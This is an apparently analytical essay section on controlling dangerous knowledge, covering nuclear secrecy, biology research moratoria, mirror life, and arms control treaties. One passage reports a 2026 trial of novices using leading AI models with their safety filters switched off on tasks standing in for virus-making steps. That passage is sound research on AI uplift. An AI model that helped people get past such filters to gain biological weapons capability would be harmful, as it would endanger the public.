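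A chokepoint still depends on some knowledge staying scarce. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used them to make material for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Secrecy about enrichment was more useful than secrecy about bomb design, because enrichment was the hardest step and a competent team could mostly work out a bomb design for itself. Sinsheimer was therefore right to focus on isotope separation when he objected to research on making it cheaper.

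### The cost of wartime secrecy to other inventors

Ordinary wartime inventions allow a better test of secrecy's effects than the Manhattan Project, which nobody can rerun in the open. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the orders by which the US Patent Office stopped inventors from disclosing inventions that might help an enemy. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, on about one application in 25, for subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal, and they could face two years in prison for disclosing their inventions. The study excludes Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret much longer.

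Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, and these attracted more than one and a half times as many later citations as the rest, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. The government cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, which meant that an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for years, while one filed in mid-1945 was secret for a few months. Gross uses this variation by comparing secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, then checking whether the gap changes with the length of secrecy.

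Secrecy reduced follow-on invention for inventors outside the official war research programme. Their secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The difference appears mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently. Gross found no such effect for government research contractors, who could ask permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

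Secrecy had a longer effect on what firms worked on. Firms with a high share of secret applications in a field were less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms that did not do research for the government. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, but Gross thinks large firms would have reacted most if that were the explanation. Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms, and found that terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946 but about as common as others by 1949.

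The secrecy orders kept ideas from the public. Gross traced 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles, and those from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only after the government lifted the orders. This does not show that the orders also kept the ideas from foreign governments. A similar search for words from Los Alamos would have suggested that its secrets were safe even while Fuchs was passing them to the Soviet Union.

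### Years gained and benefits lost

The record gives the following rough estimates:

| What people withheld | Time gained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission, 1939 | A few weeks | Very little |
| The carbon measurement, 1940 | Up to five years against Germany, perhaps much less | Britain neglected carbon too |
| Turner's prediction of plutonium, 1940 | About two months against Germany | Turner waited until 1946 for publication |
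| The first bomb designs | None against the Soviet Union, which had spies | Lost cooperation with Britain |
| Ordinary wartime inventions | Up to about five years | Less follow-on invention, and some firms left the field |

Restraint gave institutions time to act. A delay of a few years mattered a lot in 1940, when a German bomb could have decided the war. The four years after 1945 mattered much less, because governments did not agree on the Baruch Plan for international control, or on any alternative, before the Soviet test.

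The drawbacks of secrecy were tolerable partly because the secrecy was narrow. Breit's committee allowed harmless papers to be published, and the Patent Office released most of its secrets within months of the war's end. At the wartime rate, a similar programme today would cover tens of thousands of inventions a year. By contrast, from 2005 to 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 secrecy orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

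Several unusual conditions helped make nuclear restraint possible. Scientists accepted rules they would otherwise have rejected because such a dangerous secret appeared just as the war began, which Weart calls an extraordinary coincidence. The field was also small enough for Szilard's friends to reach most of it by letter, and one editor handled most of the American papers, whereas no editor has that role in a worldwide field that posts its results online.

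The reliance on fissile material is the feature of nuclear control that transfers least to other technologies. Pathogens reproduce themselves and computer programs are easy to copy, so inspectors have no fixed stock of material to measure, although skill may still be a barrier in biology. The consequences of a leak also differ. Fuchs helped one more government get a weapon that its leaders had strong reasons not to use. If he had leaked something that any small group could make at home, four years of warning would not have been reassuring.

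## Genetic engineering and limits on research

Biology is closer than nuclear physics to that more worrying case, because thousands of laboratories own the basic equipment. Biologists and governments have still tried to hold some research back, and five of their attempts are useful to compare.

| Research | What people held back | Who decided | How long | Main cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
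| Recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) | Two kinds of experiment | Leading biologists | About seven months from July 1974 | Strict rules for several years afterwards | Agreement on safeguards |
| H5N1 bird flu that spreads between mammals | Details of two papers, then further experiments | Government advisers, then the researchers | Four to six months for the papers, a year for the experiments | Delay in a small field | The advisers changed their minds, and governments wrote new rules |
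| Gain-of-function research (giving a pathogen new or stronger abilities) | US federal funding | The US government | October 2014 to December 2017, and again since May 2025 | About twenty projects interrupted in 2014 | A review system ended the first pause |
| Heritable genome editing (changes that descendants inherit) | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Scientific bodies and national laws | Still in force | Possible help for a few couples | One scientist broke the rule in 2018, but it survived |
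| Mirror bacteria (built from mirror images of natural molecules) | Creating them | Scientists, then funders | Since December 2024 | Very little so far | Still in force |

### Asilomar

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill from such work when the letter appeared. As far as anyone knows, every biologist complied with the request.

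The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these safeguards into rules for the researchers it funded. ORF Middle East credits the conference with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

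It helped Berg's group that few laboratories could do the experiments, that most of them depended on public money, and that hardly anybody was yet making a profit from the work. The pause was also short, with a meeting planned to end it. Most of the burden on researchers came from the rules that followed. In 1978 a Harvard team went to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the American rules required the highest level of containment. The team failed, but Genentech, a small private company that the NIH rules did not bind, succeeded that year with synthetic DNA.

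Officials relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the episode. That seems too harsh, because seven months was a short time to pause to find out whether a new technique was safe. But the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar is evidence only about preventing accidents among people who want to prevent them.

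### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. That December, a board advising the American government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

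This restraint came late, at the publication stage, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference and reviewers had seen the manuscripts. The government also had no workable way to give the missing details to the health officials and researchers who needed them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. Both papers appeared by June.

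Meanwhile the researchers had announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year while governments wrote rules. Advocates of the work had argued that it would show public-health laboratories which mutations to watch for, and American officials did draw up a list of them in 2012. However, a mutation can have different effects in different strains, so finding one on the list is an uncertain warning. No misuse of the papers has come to light, but this is only mildly reassuring because a bad outcome might take decades to appear.

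The dispute mainly shows how little reviewers can do once an experiment is finished. They could have asked Fouchier's and Kawaoka's funders the same questions before the work began, when a refusal would have meant there were no results to leak.

### Gain-of-function funding

The US government tried that in October 2014, after American laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox. It paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially covered some plainly protective work, including the development of mice for testing MERS treatments, and the NIH exempted about half of the projects. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The reviewers met in private and considered only a handful of proposals over the next few years.

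A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, suspended such funding elsewhere and called for a new policy within 120 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's first steps, including a June 2025 notice on terminating or suspending such research. The new policy missed its deadline by more than ten months.

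That policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, new hosts and resistance to vaccines. An independent board will review research that might fall under this ban and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals raise these concerns, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance, due in mid-November, and set up the reviews.

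Much ordinary microbiology alters which cells or animals a microbe can infect, so how much research the policy stops will depend on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says that shutting down such broad categories of research will impede responses to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would prefer to invest in safer facilities and training. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not prevent misuse of a published method. The policy addresses that danger by including information hazards in its definition of harm.

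It leaves two large gaps. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even when it involves designing new biological agents. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, the same kind of gap that Genentech benefited from in 1978. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the country would require new legislation.

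### Heritable genome editing

Embryo editing mostly endangers the resulting children and their descendants, so we can learn little from it about mass death. But it does show whether a widely shared norm can hold when the method is public and many clinics could try it.

The norm against heritable gene editing was already strong in 2015. UN News (2015) reported that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called gene editing very promising but opposed modifications that descendants would inherit, and NDTV reported that the committee called for a moratorium. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent an HIV-positive father from infecting his child, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little benefit. Several foreign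 scientists had known of his plans, but none had publicly warned about them.

As the unilateralist's curse predicts, thousands of scientists abstained, and one who judged the matter differently went ahead. But the norm recovered. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos.

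The restriction has held back little useful medicine because it is narrow. Researchers kept improving gene editing for patients, and British regulators approved the first medicine based on the CRISPR method in 2023. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Some people still want embryo editing, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced nearly $30 million for research on whether it could be made safe. Law and professional punishment have limited this use of knowledge while the knowledge itself spread, which is closer to institutional governance than to knowledge restraint. He's trial was a single breach and harmed at most the three children born from it. The same rate of compliance would be far too low for work with a pandemic virus.

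### Mirror bacteria

Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" components and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against making bacteria with both reversed. Several of them had once hoped to make such bacteria themselves. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop these bacteria, which could infect people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems.

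Adamala and colleagues' proposal meets the conditions for targeted restraint unusually well. They explain how mirror bacteria could physically cause mass death, and they estimate that the ability to create them is at least a decade away. The benefits also look small. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror organism. They therefore want to ban research that aims to create mirror bacteria and limit work on making complete sets of their components. They would leave most work on mirror molecules and synthetic cells unrestricted. They reject engineered safeguards as a solution partly because other people could copy the method and leave the safeguards out.

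Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European public funders supported related work. Researchers have since abandoned these projects or scaled them back, and the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium.

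Official responses vary in strength. Several American funders have refused to support the creation of mirror life, while UK Research and Innovation only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. A statement from a 2025 meeting held in the spirit of Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines, and in July the American gain-of-function policy barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But after a late September conference in Singapore, its hosts wrote in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in The Straits Times, that no globally binding prohibition exists and that much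 privately funded work remains outside the restrictions.

Scientists disagree about where research toward a mirror organism should stop. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, would rather nobody made a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. Others say this machinery would make useful drugs easier to manufacture. Fady said he could accept making it if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once the method had spread.

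The danger is also uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror organism, but the evidence on immune defences is weaker. Fady's centre has drawn up experiments that could reduce the uncertainty without bringing anybody closer to making one. It seems sensible to fund these experiments first, because evidence either way would make it easier to agree on a red line. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise American policymakers to start at once on the measures that take longest, such as legislation and treaties.

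### Whether a national limit slows research or moves it

A funding ban in one country may send the work elsewhere. The best evidence comes from human embryonic stem cell research, which nobody considered a threat to civilisation. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for this research to existing cell lines, though researchers could still use private money.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern counted the papers that cited the field's founding discoveries. They compared American scientists with foreign ones, and stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that had its own breakthrough in 1998 and faced no such restriction. If American output fell in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

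"Growing Stem Cells" found that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% below the expected level after the 2001 limits on federal funding. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then output recovered. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners drove the recovery. The limits therefore slowed the country's research for a few years and concentrated what remained among scientists with other funding or foreign partners.

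The effect on the world's knowledge was probably much smaller. If American scientists would otherwise have written two-fifths of the papers, and none of the lost work moved abroad, an American shortfall of 35 to 40% would have cut the world's output by about 15%. Any work that did move abroad would make the loss smaller. The comparison also includes foreign scientists, so any extra work they took on would make the American shortfall look larger than it was.

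A national limit on dangerous virology could work better or worse than the limit on stem cell research. The NIH had funded both Fouchier and Kawaoka, so an American refusal to fund the work would have affected the Dutch laboratory too. A country that pays for much of a small field has more power over it than the United States had over stem cell research, which patients' groups, states and private donors wanted to continue. In 2004 Californians voted for $3 billion in bonds to support it. Few voters would do the same for research that makes flu more transmissible. But delaying most researchers is enough for a stem cell policy to have partly worked. In virology, one foreign laboratory that completes a hazardous experiment can undo the restraint of all the others. If the work moves to a laboratory with poorer safeguards, the limit may even increase the risk.

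### The danger of identifying a pandemic virus

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who also signed the mirror life warning, argues that finding a virus in nature can be as dangerous as engineering one. Many viruses circulate in animals, and nobody knows which could cause a pandemic. If researchers test them and publish a credible finding that one probably could, they tell anyone who can make viruses which one to make. Its genome will usually be public, and Esvelt thinks thousands of people have the skills to make a virus from synthetic DNA. In Bostrom's terms, the researchers have turned a harmless genome sequence into an attention hazard.

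Scientists who value this work reply that pandemics also arise naturally. If they know which viruses threaten people, they can watch the places where those viruses might spread from animals to people, prepare tests and start developing vaccines. Esvelt answers that nobody can prove a vaccine works in people until the virus is infecting them, so an early start saves less time than one might expect.

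The disagreement depends partly on how likely people are to misuse advance identification, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, and advance identification would cut the expected deaths by a twentieth. That is equivalent to lowering the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points. If identification also enables 10,000 people to start an equally bad pandemic, the harm outweighs the benefit when their average chance of doing so in a given year exceeds one in ten million. Bostrom guessed that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could. Virologists are not a random sample, and willing people do not act every year, but the threshold still leaves an uncomfortably small margin for misuse.

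The experience of COVID-19 supports a middle course. Vaccine designers had a candidate within days of seeing the new virus's genome, partly because they had spent years studying the related virus that causes MERS. That work concerned a disease people already had and did not require ranking unknown viruses by their capacity to cause a pandemic. Laboratory tests also may not reliably predict pandemics, in which case identification is less useful to both attackers and vaccine designers. Esvelt's argument seems stronger than the opposing one when applied to ranking unknown animal viruses, but it would be a poor reason to stop sequencing samples from sick people. In 2023 the American aid agency ended a $125 million programme to search for new viruses, after biosecurity specialists objected to it.

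### Skill as a barrier

Esvelt's estimate of thousands of capable people assumes that someone with the right training can follow the published methods. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questions this assumption in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists and compares several state programmes with the efforts of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. She found that the need for tacit knowledge limited all of them, even the huge Soviet programme. Skills belonged to teams as much as to individuals, and people passed them on mainly by working side by side for years. Secrecy made this harder, because managers who kept staff apart to prevent leaks also stopped them from solving problems together.

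Aum had money, trained scientists and several years, but its attempted biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its deadly 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon. Aum's failure with biological weapons is only limited reassurance, because the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced researcher at an army laboratory, who already had the skill and so needed no new team. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases also mostly predate cheap DNA synthesis and commercial kits, which replace some skills.

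AI might supply others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, and received only safety instruction. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI models with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

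Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view, since a video can show how a skilled person's hands move. But the participants with AI got further through nearly every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

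So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Still, the results make a very large effect unlikely for these models. At the top of the plausible range, AI would have multiplied the success rate on the core tasks by 2.35, from 6.6% to about 16%. That increase is roughly a tenth of the gap between the novices' success rate and certain success, well below the quarter or half that would greatly weaken defenders in the model of the attackers' lag. The comparison is loose, because success in a laboratory differs from access to technology.

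Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it even without AI. This counts against a simple theory of tacit knowledge. The novices did much worse at choosing the right genetic sequences and materials, a task on which the AI models often gave wrong answers. Part of the barrier was therefore knowledge that people could write down, and better models might remove that part quickly.

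Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, and note that specialised biology models released since the trial make fewer such errors. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The participants in the Hong trial were beginners, mostly undergraduates, who could not always tell a good answer from a bad one. A trained biologist could, so AI may help insiders more than amateurs. Insiders are already among the people most likely to succeed.

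## What treaties and regulation have achieved

The pauses in biology mostly involved researchers who were willing to stop, but treaties also have to restrain governments that would rather cheat. Suppose a government gains *G* if it breaks an agreement and gets away with it, and loses *P* if other governments catch and punish it, which they do with probability *q*. It gains on average by cheating if (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *P*, so the others need *q* to be at least *G*/(*G* + *P*). That threshold is 90% if a secret weapon is worth nine times the loss from punishment, and 10% if the loss is nine times the gain. Since *q* depends on both detection and punishment, it is only 40% if inspectors find 80% of violations and governments punish half of those.

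### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. By March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had a plan, which Robert Oppenheimer and other technical advisers had largely written. They thought inspectors could not police national nuclear programmes, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out every dangerous activity itself, including research on weapons. States would run ordinary power stations on fuel treated so that nobody could make bombs from it, which people then wrongly believed was possible. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed.

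President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote it. He returned mining and refining to private industry, removed the great powers' veto over punishing violators, and put a survey of Soviet resources first. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

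Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Baruch Plan had more than enough causes to fail. One was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to disclose both before he decided whether to continue.

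Inspection caused a deeper problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed in arms control generally. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret programme also learn which sites to bomb. Anything that raised *q* therefore made the agreement more dangerous even for an honest Soviet government.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept this. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last, although two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

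Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have succeeded. They think success would probably have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. That seems right, although they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side. Their study also describes calls to impose control by force or the threat of it. The military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to bomb Soviet atomic plants if Moscow rejected the plan. Bertrand Russell, who had expected force to create a world government, called for the United States to threaten war. No agreement followed, and the number of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

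### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today, with a total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty, so his warning is a poor guide to what would otherwise have happened. A better comparison is the roughly thirty countries that have explored building a bomb. Ten succeeded, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its weapons.

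Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty therefore spreads nuclear knowledge on purpose, and relies on control of fissile material to stop people from using that knowledge to make weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit the material, and aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, go missing.

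A country that cheats successfully gains a great deal, because even a few bombs may deter a much stronger enemy. Iraq hid its programme from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in the 1980s by working at undeclared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only country to have built nuclear weapons after joining. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

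Scholars disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Countries that did not want bombs were the most willing to sign, so the number of members without weapons is weak evidence that it worked. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. Nicholas Miller gives more of the credit to American sanctions. He argues that sanctions look ineffective because people mostly see them used against countries that had little to lose, while the countries they deterred never started weapons programs.

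Alliances also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection, and when South Korea and Taiwan began secret programmes anyway, the United States got them to stop by threatening to withdraw its support. In 1974, India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on tighter common restrictions.

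These explanations are largely compatible. The treaty defined cheating and gave inspectors a legal right to look for it, while allies and suppliers provided most of the punishment. Either alone would probably have achieved less. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together during the Cold War because neither wanted its neighbours and allies to have nuclear weapons. This suggests that rivals can cooperate when they have the same reason to restrain other countries.

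That cooperation is now weaker. In May 2026 the treaty's members failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a review of its progress. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that single regional disputes also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Negotiators had already removed references to North Korea's programme and a call for new American and Russian arms talks. Six months later, members still disagreed about disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses (Khotcholava 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*). Their legal duties do not depend on these reviews, but a non-nuclear country may reasonably ask why it should keep its promise when the nuclear powers are neglecting theirs.

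### American and Russian arms limits

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and by 2025 the total had fallen by more than 80%. Treaties account for only part of this decline, because the United States and Russia also retired thousands of weapons without a treaty once the Cold War ended.

The last of these treaties, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. (The usual estimate of about 1,700 deployed warheads each is higher partly because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.) The two governments exchanged data, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Neither had much to gain by cheating, because a hundred hidden warheads make little difference to a country that already has over a thousand if its rival's submarines would survive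 an attack. Such an agreement is much easier to keep than one in which the first hidden bomb could be decisive.

Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending the required data, though both governments said they were still observing the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century.

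President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refused. Russia replied that limits should also cover Britain and France, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports.

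Warhead limits are harder to agree on among three countries than between two. Two rivals can both accept equal numbers, but each of three countries may insist on at least as many warheads as the other two combined, in case they act together. If the total is *S*, adding up the three demands gives *S* ≥ 2*S*, which is possible only if nobody has any warheads. Otherwise, at least one country has to accept being outnumbered by the other two combined or trust one of them not to side with the other.

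The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that they set no deadline or format and did not commit to a new treaty. It was mildly encouraging that President Xi did not repeat China's traditional demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals deeply before it will negotiate, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. But Trump said that China wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons, about half of the American total, in return for stopping its own build-up, and that this would be hard for him to do.

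### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and, within about two years of signing it, founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed biological weapons. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it, and the Russian government admitted it only in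 1992.

With no inspectors, *q* was close to zero, so even a modest military advantage made cheating worthwhile. Without inspections, Soviet leaders also could not confirm that the United States had closed its own programme, as President Nixon had announced in 1969, and many Soviet officials seem to have believed that it was continuing in secret. Their suspicion does not excuse Biopreparat, but it suggests that verification can reassure governments as well as detect cheating.

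Inspectors might not have been enough. A biological weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory, and it can grow bacteria in days, so it doesn't need a stockpile. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989 and told the British what he knew. When British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, they saw much that alarmed them, but their hosts denied everything.

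Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and research on defences. Those were real drawbacks, but the decision left the convention with far weaker checks than the one on chemical weapons, even though it covers some of the most dangerous weapons.

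### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared (OPCW, 2023). Russia had held 39,967 tonnes, more than half of the total, and the OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had finished destroying them (OPCW, 2017). The work took years longer than planned, but it is still the only time that governments have destroyed every declared stockpile of a whole class of weapons under international inspection. It helped that most armies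 no longer valued chemical weapons very highly. Protective suits and masks blunt the weapons' effect on trained soldiers, so they are far more useful against civilians without that protection.

In August 2013, before Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, its armed forces attacked Ghouta with sarin. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the death toll at roughly 1,400. Facing the threat of American air strikes, the government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But the government kept some weapons back and used sarin and chlorine again in 2017.

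In Syria, detection worked reasonably well, but punishment failed. The inspectors had long known of gaps in Syria's declaration, and in 2023 they said it could not be considered accurate and complete. But they could not search freely, Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not make the government give up what it had hidden.

The inspectors found much more after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that more than 100 sites may have belonged to the programme, in addition to the 26 already known. The inspectors also found rockets of the type used in Ghouta and bombs matching those dropped in 2017. The new government destroyed 42 bombs under supervision in August 2026 and has handed over more than 100,000 documents,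 according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

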